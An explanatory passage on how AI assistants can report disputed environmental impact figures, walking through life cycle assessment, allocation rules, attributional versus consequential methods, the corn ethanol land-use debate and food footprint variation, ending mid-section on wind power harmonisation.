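# How AI assistants can report disputed impact figures honestly

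## What is an impact estimate, and what can go wrong when an assistant gives one?

An impact estimate is a number for how much harm or benefit a product, act or policy causes, such as kilograms of greenhouse gas per kilogram of beef or litres of water per chatbot reply. For products, analysts usually calculate these figures with life cycle assessment (LCA), the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Companies use the results in product design and labelling, and governments use them in planning. The public sees them in newspapers, on packaging and now in AI assistants' replies.

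Suppose somebody asks an assistant for the carbon footprint of a beef burger. A bad reply would give only "4.21 kg CO2e per 100 g patty". (CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, puts different greenhouse gases on one scale by their warming effect.) Sierra Club (2024), an American environmental group, published that figure in an article encouraging people to eat less beef. But the trade magazine Food Engineering, reporting on a study by Kurt Schmidinger and Elke Stehfest, gave 335 kg of CO2 for a kilogram of Brazilian beef and 22 kg for Dutch beef, after counting the carbon that the land could otherwise take up. That is 33.5 kg or 2.2 kg for a 100-gram patty. The decimals in 4.21 mean little to someone who doesn't know where the cattle grazed or what the analyst counted.

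The other bad reply is to explain only that the footprint depends on the breed, the feed, the country and the design of the study. This is true, but the person who asked still doesn't know whether the burger matters, even though there is evidence about it. The same Sierra Club article describes a study in the *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* in which giving up beef for one meal could halve the carbon footprint of a person's food that day.

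### From a wheat field to a number

Two international standards govern LCA: ISO 14040 sets out the principles and framework, and ISO 14044 the detailed requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2006) confirmed the current edition of ISO 14040 in 2022. The standard divides the work into four phases: goal and scope definition, inventory analysis, impact assessment and interpretation. *Environmental management* (Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality, 2023) reproduces its text as a draft national standard. A loaf of bread is easier to follow through these phases than a burger, and *The environmental impact of fertilizer embodied in a wheat-to-bread supply chain* (Goucher, Bruce and colleagues, 2017) follows one using data from a British farm, mill and bakery.

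In the goal and scope phase, analysts decide what they want to know, for whom, and what they will count. Goucher and colleagues wanted to find where in the chain the damage arises, so that farmers, millers and bakers could share the job of reducing it. Their functional unit, the amount of product or service that the final number refers to, was one 800-gram wholegrain loaf. The functional unit matters most in comparisons. *Goal Definition and Scoping*, a chapter of a US Environmental Protection Agency guide, uses the example of bar soap and liquid soap, which should be compared by number of handwashings rather than by weight because people use them up at different rates. If one wash takes 5 cubic millimetres of bar soap or 10 of liquid soap, the analyst should compare 5,000 cubic millimetres of bar soap with 10,000 of liquid soap, since each is enough for 1,000 handwashings.

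The bread team also drew a system boundary, the line between the processes a study counts and those it leaves out. Theirs ran from the field to the bakery gate, so it included fertiliser, harvesting, grain drying, milling, baking and the plastic wrapper, but not the customer's freezer, toaster or bin.

The inventory lists physical quantities. One loaf took 0.72 square metres of land, which yielded 688 grams of grain using 42 grams of granular ammonium nitrate and smaller amounts of other fertilisers. The mill rejected about 3% of the grain on delivery, lost around 22% more in cleaning and extraction, and used roughly 0.07 kWh of electricity to produce 520 grams of flour. The bakery added water, sugar and other ingredients and used another 0.09 kWh, as well as gas for the ovens.

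Some of what doesn't end up in the loaf is sold as by-products, so analysts have to decide how much of the impact to assign to the loaf. They use the term "allocation" for the rule that divides a process's impact among its products. Goucher and colleagues divided by mass, because the by-products have many different uses and their prices fluctuate. If a mill turns 100 kg of grain into 78 kg of flour and 22 kg of saleable bran, a mass rule assigns 78% of the impact to the flour. A price rule assigns the flour more than 78% whenever it sells for more per kilogram than the bran.

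Impact assessment converts the ledger into environmental effects. For climate, most of the work is multiplication. Bramwell, Ingledew and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting*, describe how British organisations do it: they take a quantity of some activity, such as the oil that a boiler burns, and multiply it by a conversion factor. An emission factor is a factor of this kind, the emissions per unit of activity. Over a whole life cycle:

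footprint = sum, over all activities, of (amount of activity × emission factor)

The bread team attributed 0.256 kg CO2e per loaf to ammonium nitrate. Dividing that by the loaf's 42 grams of granules gives a factor of roughly 6 kg CO2e per kilogram of fertiliser. That factor includes the factory's emissions and the nitrous oxide that soil microbes later release from the fertiliser in the field.

The "equivalent" in CO2e refers to a second multiplication, in which analysts multiply the mass of each gas by its global warming potential. This is the warming a kilogram of the gas causes over a chosen period, relative to a kilogram of CO2. Bramwell and colleagues use 100-year values of 28 for methane and 265 for nitrous oxide. The nitrous oxide from the loaf's fertiliser comes to 0.083 kg CO2e, which at a weighting of 265 is about 0.3 grams of the gas itself.

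The whole loaf came to 0.589 kg CO2e: 0.388 from the farm, 0.028 from the mill and 0.173 from the bakery. The team calculated five other impacts, including acidification and toxicity to people, and reported each separately.

In the interpretation phase, analysts work out which conclusions the numbers can support. Growing the wheat accounts for about two thirds of the loaf's footprint and ammonium nitrate alone for 43%, against 3% for packaging, so a baker who wants a greener loaf should look at how the wheat is grown before looking at the packaging. The least certain input is the nitrous oxide, since researchers dispute how to estimate it. If the true amount is double the team's figure, the loaf's footprint rises from 0.589 to 0.672 kg and the farm's share from 66% to 70%. If it is zero, the footprint falls to 0.506 kg and the farm's share to 60%. Practitioners call this check a sensitivity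 analysis. The advice to the baker holds in both cases, but the footprint varies too much to justify reporting it to three decimal places.

### Four sources of doubt

Ekvall (2020), who had worked in the field for more than three decades, writes in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* that the results of life cycle assessment (LCA) have contradicted one another almost from the start. He suggests that LCA is better regarded as a family of methods than as a single method. But differences in method are only one source of uncertainty in impact estimates, and different sources call for different remedies.

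Measurement error is the gap between a recorded quantity and the real one. The British government's emission factor for coach travel rose by 42 to 43% in 2026. The companion list of changes to the factors, *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting* (Bert, Bahou and Robertson, 2026), reports that a large operator had supplied new data, which replaced older figures that implied unrealistically full coaches. More and better data reduce this kind of doubt.

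Real variability is the difference between actual farms, factories, places and years. The conservation organisation WWF gives a worldwide range of 93 to 605 kg for the slaughter weight of beef cattle, and the time cattle spend in each stage of rearing also varies a great deal by region. More data can describe this spread but can't reduce it, although someone who knows where the beef in a particular burger came from can get a narrower estimate for that burger. Wheat farms vary too. The loaf's wheat data came from a farm in the top quarter for yield and efficiency, so 0.589 kg is probably not the footprint of an average British loaf.

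Method spread comes from analysts' choices of boundary, allocation, metric or model. Cattle produce a lot of methane, and IPCC (2021), the United Nations' climate science panel, puts methane's global warming potential at 81.2 over 20 years and 27.9 over 100, so even perfect measurements of one herd would give two different footprints. Ekvall discusses a more fundamental choice between two kinds of LCA. An attributional LCA assigns a product its share of existing impacts, while a consequential LCA estimates what changes if people make more or less of it. More data will not settle which of these a diner meant to ask about, so an analyst can only state the choice or show the result under each.

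People can accept the same physical results and still disagree about values. Imagine a fertiliser that lowers a loaf's greenhouse gas emissions but increases its pollution of rivers. Whether the loaf has improved depends on how much one cares about each effect, and more data cannot settle that. The ISO 14040 text from the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality states that there is "no scientific basis for reducing LCA results to a single overall score", because the weighting requires value choices. Disagreement about values can overlap with method spread. For example, choosing 20 years over 100 for methane is a technical setting, but also partly a view about how much near-term warming matters.

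A published number can change for several of these reasons at once. The British emission factor for grid electricity fell by 26% between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Bert and colleagues attribute 16 percentage points of that fall to changes in the grid between 2023 and 2024, and another 3 to changes between 2024 and 2025. The remaining 6 to 7 points came from changes and corrections to the method, including a better treatment of imported power and the removal of a small double count. The 26% figure therefore overstates how much cleaner British electricity became in a year, because it combines two years of grid changes with revisions to the method.

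### Too much confidence and too little

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. If an assistant says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. For ranges, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. If 90% intervals contain the true value only six times in ten instead of nine, they are too narrow. A range of 0.1 to 1,000 kg for every burger would have nearly perfect coverage but be too wide to be useful.

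Coverage also assumes that there is a true value for the range to contain. A burger's footprint has a true value only after somebody has chosen the boundary, the allocation rule and the period over which methane's warming is counted. Until then, a range for "the footprint of a burger" mixes answers to different questions.

False precision means stating a number more exactly or more confidently than the evidence allows. The 4.21 reply is a clear example. Rounding it to "about 4" would fix only part of the problem, because the reader still wouldn't know that the estimate for Brazilian beef can be around eight times higher when an analyst counts the land's carbon. An interval of 4.1 to 4.3 kg would be just as misleading, even if it looked scientific.

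An assistant over-hedges when it expresses so much doubt, or withholds so much information, that its answer no longer helps with a choice the evidence could inform. How much hedging is too much depends on the choice. A diner deciding between beef and beans needs only a rough ordering and can ignore most of the uncertainty. A company preparing its emissions report needs the right factor for the right year, so a warning that would be useless to the diner may prevent a mistake in the report.

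### Why a chat reply is not a short report

The EPA chapter, *Goal Definition and Scoping*, instructs LCA practitioners to report every assumption alongside the final results, since readers may otherwise misinterpret them. If a company wants to tell the public that its product is greener than a competitor's, ISO 14040 also requires a critical review, which may involve a panel of three or more people under an independent chair. A person who asks an assistant whether a plant-based patty is better than a beef one is asking for the same sort of claim, but the assistant can answer in two sentences without any review.

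Because the reply is brief, the assistant also makes its own goal and scope decisions, often without showing them. "A beef burger" might mean 100 grams of mince, or it might include the bun and cheese. The estimate might cover impacts only up to the farm gate, or all the way to the plate. A reader who sees only a number may not know that the assistant made these choices.

An assistant's errors can also reach more people than an article's. Someone who reads three articles about beef has a fair chance of noticing three different numbers, but an assistant can give the same figure to everybody who asks, which hides the disagreement. Old figures can persist in the same way. An assistant that applied the 2025 British electricity factor to power used in 2026 would overstate the emissions by about 35%, and it would repeat the mistake in every such answer until somebody corrected it.

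A sceptical reader of the bread study can find the bakery gate, the mass rule and the unusually efficient farm. Readers of a chat reply rarely see the source, so the wording around the number has to convey any doubt they need to know about. Unlike a printed report, though, an assistant can find out what the number is for before choosing one.

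## How do boundaries and sharing rules change the number?

Goucher and colleagues divided their mill's emissions between flour and by-products by mass. Dividing them by price would have given the flour a somewhat larger share. The choice matters more when one process makes two products of very different value, as a dairy farm does. An analyst can then change a product's footprint severalfold just by switching rules.

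### Dividing a dairy farm's emissions

A hypothetical farm emits 10,000 kg CO2e a year and sells 8,000 kg of milk at 0.40 euros per kilogram and 400 kg of meat at 2 euros per kilogram. Even if everyone accepts these figures, the milk's footprint depends on how the analyst divides the emissions between milk and meat.

An analyst who divides the emissions by mass spreads them evenly over 8,400 kg of product, so milk and meat are each assigned 10,000 ÷ 8,400 = 1.19 kg CO2e per kilogram. Dividing by revenue assigns more of the emissions to the meat. Milk earns the farm 3,200 euros and meat earns 800, so milk is assigned 80% of the emissions. That is 8,000 kg CO2e for 8,000 kg of milk, or 1.0 kg per kilogram. The other 2,000 kg is assigned to 400 kg of meat, or 5.0 kg per kilogram.

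The analyst can also assign all of the farm's emissions to the milk and then subtract the emissions the meat avoids elsewhere. If each kilogram of meat replaces beef that would have caused 20 kg CO2e, the analyst subtracts 400 × 20 = 8,000 kg. That leaves 2,000 kg for the milk, or 0.25 kg CO2e per kilogram of milk.

| Rule | Milk (kg CO2e per kg) | Meat (kg CO2e per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| By mass | 1.19 | 1.19 |
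| By price | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit for replaced beef | 0.25 | 20 (the credit) |

If the milk gets a credit for the beef that the farm's meat replaces, its footprint depends on beef farms that the analyst hasn't measured. If the replaced beef has a footprint of 25 kg per kilogram, the milk's footprint is zero, and at 30 kg it is minus 0.25. Schmidinger and Stehfest's figures for beef would give the milk 0.15 if the meat replaces Dutch beef (22 kg) and minus 15.5 if it replaces Brazilian beef (335 kg). Those results are also inconsistent, because the beef figures include carbon that the land could otherwise take up and the farm's own 10,000 kg does not.

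*Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States* (Scully, Norris and colleagues, 2021) summarises the order of preference in ISO 14044. The first choice is to expand the system to include whatever the second product replaces. If analysts can't do that, they should model what causes the emissions, for example how much of a cow's feed goes into milk and how much into growth. The last choice is to share emissions by revenue. On the invented farm, the first choice gives the milk 0.25 and the last gives it 1.0, so two analysts could both follow the standard and get figures that differ fourfold.

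Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* that "system expansion" can mean two things. An analyst can report the products together, which on this farm means 25 kg CO2e for 20 kg of milk plus 1 kg of meat, or subtract a credit for the meat, which is called substitution. Suppose an invented plant drink causes 0.5 kg CO2e per kilogram. Matching the farm's output would take 20 kg of the drink and 1 kg of ordinary beef, which together cause 10 + 20 = 30 kg, compared with the farm's 25 kg. Substitution gives 0.5 kg per kilogram for the drink and 0.25 kg for the milk. Dairy therefore has lower emissions under both methods, by a sixth when the products are reported together and by half with substitution. Under the price rule, the plant drink has lower emissions, at 0.5 kg per kilogram compared with 1.0 kg for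 milk.

Some practitioners reject substitution in attributional studies because they want the footprints of all products to add up to the world's total impact. Finnveden and colleagues reply that footprints don't add up to that total anyway. The same litre of diesel is counted in the footprints of the fuel, the truck that burns it and the waste service that runs the truck.

Ekvall defends the price rule for attributional studies. Businesses usually run a process for the profit they expect from it, so a product's share of the revenue is a reasonable proxy for its share of the responsibility. Price is also sometimes the only property that two products share, as with steel and the waste heat from a steel mill. Critics object that footprints then change with market prices. If the price of meat on the invented farm doubled, the milk's footprint would fall from 1.0 to 0.83 and the meat's would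 rise from 5.0 to 8.3, even though the farming hadn't changed. Ekvall suggests averaging prices over several years. He accepts that the profit argument is weak for landfills and municipal wastewater plants, since nobody runs them for profit.

The price rule is the safer choice for someone who only wants a footprint for milk, because it doesn't depend on a guess about beef from other farms. But a government deciding whether to subsidise dairy farming would miss most of the effect if it ignored the beef that the extra meat from dairy herds might replace.

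### A product's share or a decision's effect

The person asking about milk wants an attributional figure, which is the product's share of existing impacts. The government needs a consequential figure, which estimates what its decision would change. Ekvall writes that practitioners established the distinction in the 1990s to resolve disputes over input data and allocation.

The invented farm's milk has an attributional footprint of 1.0 per kilogram under the price rule, but producing one more kilogram adds only 0.25 if the extra meat replaces beef. The meat's attributional footprint is 5.0 per kilogram, but buying a kilogram adds 20 under Ekvall's simplified model, which assumes that demand for a by-product doesn't increase its supply. A farmer doesn't keep more dairy cows because one more diner wants the meat, so the diner takes it from another customer, who then buys beef from elsewhere.

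The two approaches also use different data. In an invented example, an electricity grid gets 80% of its power from wind, at 10 g CO2e per kWh, and 20% from gas, at 400 g. An attributional study would use the average, 88 g. But if the wind turbines already run at full output, the extra power for a heater comes from the gas plant, at 400 g per kWh. Over a longer period, higher demand may lead a company to build another wind farm, and the figure for the extra power falls towards 10 g. According to Ekvall, these long-term effects on what gets built usually matter more for the environment than short-term changes in how much existing plants generate.

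Ekvall uses expected value to argue that even one household can affect what gets built. The household's lighting has a tiny chance of triggering a new power station, but the station's capacity would be far larger than the lighting's use. Multiplying the small chance by the large capacity gives an expected increase of one kilowatt-hour of yearly capacity for each extra kilowatt-hour of yearly use.

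The case for consequential LCA is that decision-makers want to know what their decisions will do, and an average can mislead them badly, as the heater shows. But nobody can observe what would have happened if they had decided otherwise. Ekvall describes models of Swedish electricity in which the marginal effects vary greatly with assumptions about investment costs, fuel prices and policy. He concludes that the actual effects of a small change in demand will remain basically unknown.

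Attributional studies are cheaper and easier to explain, and they need fewer forecasts. They are useful for finding the stage of a supply chain that causes most of the damage, such as the fertiliser in the bread study. Finnveden and colleagues add that a sound decision need not rest on tracing the consequences of a purchase, because somebody may just want the product with the lower impact. They also doubt that the line between the two approaches is sharp. For example, some practitioners consider environmental labels a typical use of attributional LCA, while others argue that labels exist to influence decisions and so need consequential figures.

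Bamber, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing sources and analysis of uncertainty*, reviewed 2,687 LCA case studies from 2014 to 2018. Fewer than a fifth included any uncertainty analysis. They classed 94% of the studies as purely attributional and 5% as purely consequential, so an assistant that repeats a published footprint is very likely to be giving an attributional one, even when the user asked what would change if they stopped buying beef.

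### How land-use change reverses the answer on corn ethanol

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel suppliers to blend biofuels into transport fuel. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* that conventional biofuels must have life cycle emissions at least 20% lower than petrol's, and that nearly all of this fuel is corn ethanol. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about whether corn ethanol meets that requirement.

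The early calculations were simple. In one standard model, growing the corn emits 24 g CO2e per megajoule of fuel, refining emits 40 g and burning emits 71 g. The corn absorbs 62 g from the air as it grows. The net total is 74 g, allowing for rounding, which is 20% less than petrol's 92 g.

Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, widened the boundary to include emissions from land-use change. They reasoned that when corn goes into fuel, food prices rise and farmers around the world plough up forest and grassland to replace the missing grain. Their model projected that an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year would bring 10.8 million more hectares into cultivation, releasing an average of 351 tonnes of CO2e per hectare, or about 3.8 billion tonnes in total. Dividing that by 30 years of production, at about 21.4 megajoules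 per litre, gives roughly 105 g per megajoule, close to the 104 g they report. Including these emissions raises ethanol's total from 74 to 177 g per megajoule, nearly double petrol's.

The 30-year period is another boundary. Clearing land releases most of its carbon early, while the emissions avoided by burning less petrol add up year by year. Searchinger and colleagues calculated that ethanol would need 167 years to offset the carbon released from the land, so an analyst who spread the same release over 200 years would find that ethanol emits less than petrol. They chose 30 years because they considered emission cuts in that period both difficult and important, and because people usually see ethanol as a bridge to better technology.

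Thirteen years later, Scully and colleagues estimated ethanol's total at 51.4 g, 46% below petrol, with only 3.9 g from land-use change. Farms and refineries had become more efficient, but land-use change accounts for 100 g of the roughly 126 g difference between the two totals.

Much of the disagreement is about what farmers do when corn prices rise. Searchinger and colleagues assumed no net gain in yields beyond existing trends, reasoning that poorer land and reduced crop rotation would cancel out gains from irrigation and fertiliser. Scully and colleagues set criteria that favoured models in which a 10% price rise lifts yields by about 2 to 3%. They also wanted models that let farmers use existing cropland more intensively, for example by growing two crops a year. They cite a study that attributed two thirds of the growth in the world's harvested area between 2004–2006 and 2010–2012 to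 such intensification.

Spawn-Lee (2021), in *Comment on 'Carbon Intensity of corn ethanol in the United States'*, objects that these criteria remove nearly all the high estimates and probably count some of the same yield gains twice. More intensive farming presumably needs more fertiliser, but Scully and colleagues took their fertiliser emissions from separate sources that don't appear to include the increase.

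Spawn-Lee made a more specific criticism of their figure for American land. Scully and colleagues had run a soil carbon calculator and got minus 2.3 g, which would mean that new cornfields store carbon. Spawn-Lee reran it with both of its land scenarios and all three of its sets of soil data, and only the combination that Scully and colleagues had used gave a negative result. That combination treats land that farmers rotate between crops and pasture as if it had just spent 25 years under crops, so it has little carbon left to lose. A different set of soil data gives plus 8.7 g and raises the total for land-use change to 14.7 g. Using that total would raise Scully and colleagues' overall figure to about 62 g, which is still a third below petrol.

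Lark and colleagues do reverse it, at least in some models. They compared observed changes in American farmland from 2008 to 2016 with an estimate of what would have happened without the 2007 expansion of the fuel programme. They attribute 2.1 million hectares of additional cropland to the expansion. They put the resulting emissions within the United States at 38.7 g per megajoule, with 29.7 g from carbon in the land and 9.0 g from nitrous oxide due to extra fertiliser. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had projected minus 3.8 g for American land. Replacing that figure with 38.7 g raises the EPA's total from 73.2 to 115.7 g (73.2 + 3.8 + 38.7). The same replacement in GREET, a model from Argonne National Laboratory, raises ethanol from 53.6 to 90.3 g, which is still slightly below petrol.

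| Estimate for corn ethanol | Land-use change (g CO2e per MJ) | Total (g CO2e per MJ) | Against petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, land left out | not counted | 74 | −20% |
| Searchinger and colleagues, land included | 104 | 177 | +93% |
| Scully and colleagues | 3.9 | 51.4 | −46% |
| EPA's projection for 2022 | 26.3 | 73.2 | −21% |
| EPA's projection with the US figure from Lark and colleagues | 68.8 | 115.7 | +24% |
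| GREET, 2020 version | 7.4 | 53.6 | −42% |
| GREET with the US figure from Lark and colleagues | 44.1 | 90.3 | −3% |

Lark and colleagues call these replacements partial revisions and say that a proper answer needs a full reanalysis with consistent boundaries. The table supports their caution, because the same American figure puts ethanol's total above petrol's with EPA's other numbers and below it with GREET's. The main reason is that EPA counts 30.1 g for land in other countries, while GREET counts 5.4 g.

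Some critics criticised the economics. Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022) argued in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study* that Lark and colleagues had linked corn prices to ethanol using an unusual five-year period, and that their estimated corn prices without the programme fell below the cost of production in 8 of 11 years. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Falconi et al* that those prices still covered farmers' operating costs, which are what matter when farmers decide what to plant. They also showed that their estimates of price rises and land conversion fall within the range of other studies, and attributed the high total mostly to the carbon released per hectare.

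The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also focused on carbon per hectare. According to its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), most of the new cropland in the study came from the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to retire fields for 10 to 15 years at a time. Such a field can't lose more soil carbon than it gained while resting. The losses in the study average 72.7 tonnes CO2e per acre, so a field that had rested for 15 years would have needed to gain 4.85 tonnes per acre a year. USDA's own model uses about 0.4. USDA concedes that some fields rest for longer, but even 30 years of rest would require a gain of 2.42 tonnes a year.

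Field measurements suggest that one side's estimate may be too low and the other's too high. Spawn-Lee cites studies of retired land that farmers ploughed again. They found either no clear change or losses of up to 154 tonnes CO2e per hectare, and Spawn-Lee knows of none that found a gain. That counts against the negative figure from Scully and colleagues. But the average from Lark and colleagues, about 181 tonnes per hectare, is higher than the largest of those losses. Their average also covers other kinds of land and the carbon in plants, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that their figure is too high for retired fields.

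How much the carbon per hectare matters depends on the rest of the model. With EPA's figures for everything else and the 9.0 g for fertiliser, ethanol's emissions match petrol's once carbon from American land reaches about 7 g per megajoule, a quarter of Lark and colleagues' estimate. With GREET's figures, it would have to reach 32.5 g, slightly more than their estimate.

USDA reports that Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*, found that Lark and colleagues had counted fertiliser emissions twice when they added their figure to EPA's. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) deny this in *Reply to Taheripour et al*. Removing the whole 9.0 g would leave the revised EPA total at 106.7 g, still above petrol, so the soil matters more than the possible double counting.

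Several participants have interests in the outcome. The ethanol trade group Growth Energy carries the Scully review, which Alarcon Falconi co-wrote, on its website. On the other side, the National Wildlife Federation funded the Lark study, as the Renewable Fuels Association's *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022) points out. These interests are reasons to check the assumptions carefully, but they aren't evidence of how much carbon a ploughed field loses.

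In 2023 EPA ran the same corn ethanol scenario through five models to find out where they differ. One cause of the differences is each model's assumption about which land farmers could convert. *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates* compares three versions of one model, including one that treats 90% of certain land as unavailable. This assumption was the third most influential parameter for emissions from land-use change.

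Estimates vary even more across bioenergy as a whole. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 paper by McManus and colleagues for a range of −56 to 163 g CO2e per megajoule, depending on system boundaries and assumptions about soil. A fuel's estimate can fall below zero if the analyst credits it with carbon that its crop stores in the soil, or with emissions that its by-products prevent. For corn ethanol, Scully and colleagues report that the by-product credit alone varies from 8 to 24 g depending on the allocation method. A shared method would narrow the range but not eliminate it, because fields and refineries also differ.

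For corn ethanol, an assistant could say that the fuel is better than petrol if land-use change is small and worse if it is large, and that researchers still disagree about which is true. That would be more useful than answering "somewhere between −56 and 163", which is accurate but of little help. An assistant needs the same care over boundaries when it reports AI's own energy use, because one figure may cover only the chips and another the whole data centre.

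### How the choice of metric changes the result

Two analysts who agree on the boundary and the allocation can still get different totals from the same gases if one uses the IPCC's 20-year weight for methane (81.2) and the other its 100-year weight (27.9).

Methane's weight is lower over 100 years than over 20 because methane lasts about 12 years in the air on average, while much of the CO2 remains for centuries. If methane decays exponentially at that rate, it traps about 81% of the heat it will ever trap in the first 20 years. Extending the period to 100 years therefore adds little to methane's total but much more to CO2's.

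The effect on a footprint depends on how much of it is methane. Since 81.2 ÷ 27.9 = 2.91, and the weight of nitrous oxide barely changes between the two periods:

20-year footprint = 100-year footprint × (1 + 1.91 × methane's share of the 100-year footprint)

Suppose that methane makes up half of the invented dairy farm's 10,000 kg CO2e on the 100-year scale. On the 20-year scale, the farm emits about 19,550 kg CO2e, and the price rule assigns the milk 1.96 kg per kilogram instead of 1.0. An invented food that emits only CO2, at 1.5 kg per kilogram, has the same figure on both scales, so it is worse than the milk over 100 years but better over 20. An assistant that collects numbers from different web pages could easily make the mistake of comparing a 20-year figure for one food with a 100-year figure for another.

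Climate may also be the wrong impact to measure, or only one of several. *Life Cycle Assessment of grocery carrier bags* (Danish Environmental Protection Agency, 2018) compared other bags with a thin plastic carrier reused as a bin liner. A shopper would have to use a conventional cotton bag at least 52 times to match the plastic one on climate alone, and at least 7,100 times to match it on every impact assessed. For organic cotton, the figures were 149 and 20,000. Someone who used the conventional cotton bag twice a week would reach 52 uses in six months and 7,100 in about 68 years.

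The calculation is much the same for each kind of damage. Analysts divide the cotton bag's impact by the plastic bag's, so a cotton bag with 52 times the climate impact needs 52 uses. For the larger count of 7,100 uses, they took the highest result among all the impacts, which for cotton was damage to the ozone layer. A cotton bag used 1,000 times has done far less climate damage than the plastic bags it replaced, but it still fails the stricter test, which requires it to match plastic on every impact. Whether a shopper should care about every impact that much is a value judgement, and a newspaper that prints only "7,100 times" makes that judgement for its readers.

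Both counts also assume that the shopper is deciding which new bag to get. If the shopper already owns a cotton bag, it has already been made, so using it again adds almost nothing. Taking a new plastic bag adds to demand for plastic bags, so the cotton bag is usually the better choice even on its second trip.

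## How far do published estimates differ, and which comparisons survive?

An analyst can calculate one farm's footprint with several methods to see how much the choice of method changes the result, or apply one method to many farms to see how much the farms themselves differ. Researchers have done both for food, and which source of variation is larger depends on the impact they measure.

### One method on 38,700 farms

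*Reducing food's environmental impacts through producers and consumers* (Poore and Nemecek, 2018) combines data from about 38,700 farms in 119 countries. Poore and Nemecek identified 1,530 published studies, added data that 139 researchers sent them, and kept the 570 studies that met 11 criteria for a consistent method. If a study omitted a source of emissions, they calculated it from the study's data on fertiliser, irrigation, soil and climate. Each footprint runs from the farm's inputs to the shop, and countries that produce more of a food count for more in its average. The 40 foods in the data supply about 90% of the world's protein and calories.

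The table gives emissions and land use per 100 grams of protein, or per litre for the two milks. "Low" means the 10th percentile, so about a tenth of production has a smaller impact.

| Food | Emissions, low (kg CO2e) | Emissions, mean (kg CO2e) | Land, low (m² for a year) | Land, mean (m² for a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef from beef herds | 20 | 50 | 42 | 164 |
| Beef from dairy herds | 9.1 | 17 | 7.3 | 22 |
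| Chicken and other poultry | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Eggs | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Tofu | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Beans and other pulses | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Peas | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Cow's milk | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Soy milk | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At the 90th percentile, the figure for beef is 105 kg, about five times the low figure for beef herds and twice the published mean of 50 kg. The mean is a poor guide to a typical beef farm because the highest-impact quarter of beef-herd producers cause 56% of the emissions. If each quarter supplies the same amount of protein, that quarter averages 112 kg and the rest average 29 kg.

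Poore and Nemecek found the same high variation in emissions within the US corn belt, the Australian wheat belt and the Yangtze basin as in their worldwide data. They also found that indicators such as crop yield and milk yield per cow generally predict impact poorly. In 47 of 48 cases, the indicator explained at most 27% of the variation. Deforestation and farming on carbon-rich soils such as peat matter more, accounting on average for 42% of the variance in a product's agricultural emissions.

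Some of this spread will be measurement error and differences in method that got past the 11 criteria. Although *Science* published an erratum in February 2019, the data's median reference year is still 2010, so the figures don't reflect changes farmers have made since then.

### Several methods on the same pigs

Cherubini, Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in LCA case study due to allocation approaches*, did the reverse, keeping the farm data the same and varying the method. They modelled Brazilian pork production with four ways of handling manure: storing it as slurry in tanks, composting it, digesting it and flaring the gas, or digesting it and burning the gas for energy. For each system, they calculated the impacts of 1,000 kg of carcasses under four approaches to by-products and five impact assessment methods. Any differences between the results for one manure system are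 therefore method spread.

For the slurry tanks, the climate footprint was 3,503 kg CO2e under the by-product rule that gave the lowest result and 4,332 kg under the one that gave the highest, a difference of 24%. Changing the impact assessment method barely affected the footprint, because all five methods follow the IPCC's model with a 100-year period. But the same system's score for toxicity to freshwater life was 7.94 under one method and 1,915 under another, a 241-fold difference even after conversion to a common unit.

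In Poore and Nemecek's data, average pig meat causes 65% more emissions than low-impact pig meat (7.6 kg against 4.6 kg per 100 grams of protein), so the farm probably affects pork's climate footprint more than the by-product rule does. The choice of method can outweigh every other factor in estimates of freshwater toxicity, and it can also dominate climate footprints. When Searchinger and colleagues included land-use change in the footprint of corn ethanol, the total more than doubled.

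Published error bars usually omit the variation that comes from the choice of method. Bamber and colleagues looked at 470 attributional studies that included some uncertainty analysis. Of these, 87% covered uncertainty in the data, 16% covered the analysts' choices and 11% covered the models. Only eight studies covered all three. If a study reports "20 kg, plus or minus 2", another careful analyst could still get 30 kg.

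### Recalculating the electricity studies

Researchers can recalculate published estimates with the same boundaries and the same values for important inputs to try to remove differences that come from method. They call this harmonisation. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called NLR, did this for electricity, and its *Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization* describes an update that covers about 3,000 assessments.

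For wind power, much of the calculation is a division:

emissions per kWh = life cycle emissions ÷ (capacity × capacity factor × hours in service)

A turbine's capacity factor is the share of its maximum output that it actually produces. Suppose a 2-megawatt turbine causes 1,400 tonnes of CO2e over a 20-year life. An analyst who assumes a capacity factor of 25% expects 87,600 megawatt-hours and gets 16 g per kWh. Another who assumes 40% expects 140,160 megawatt-hours and gets 10 g. If both assume 30%, they get the same result, 13.3 g.

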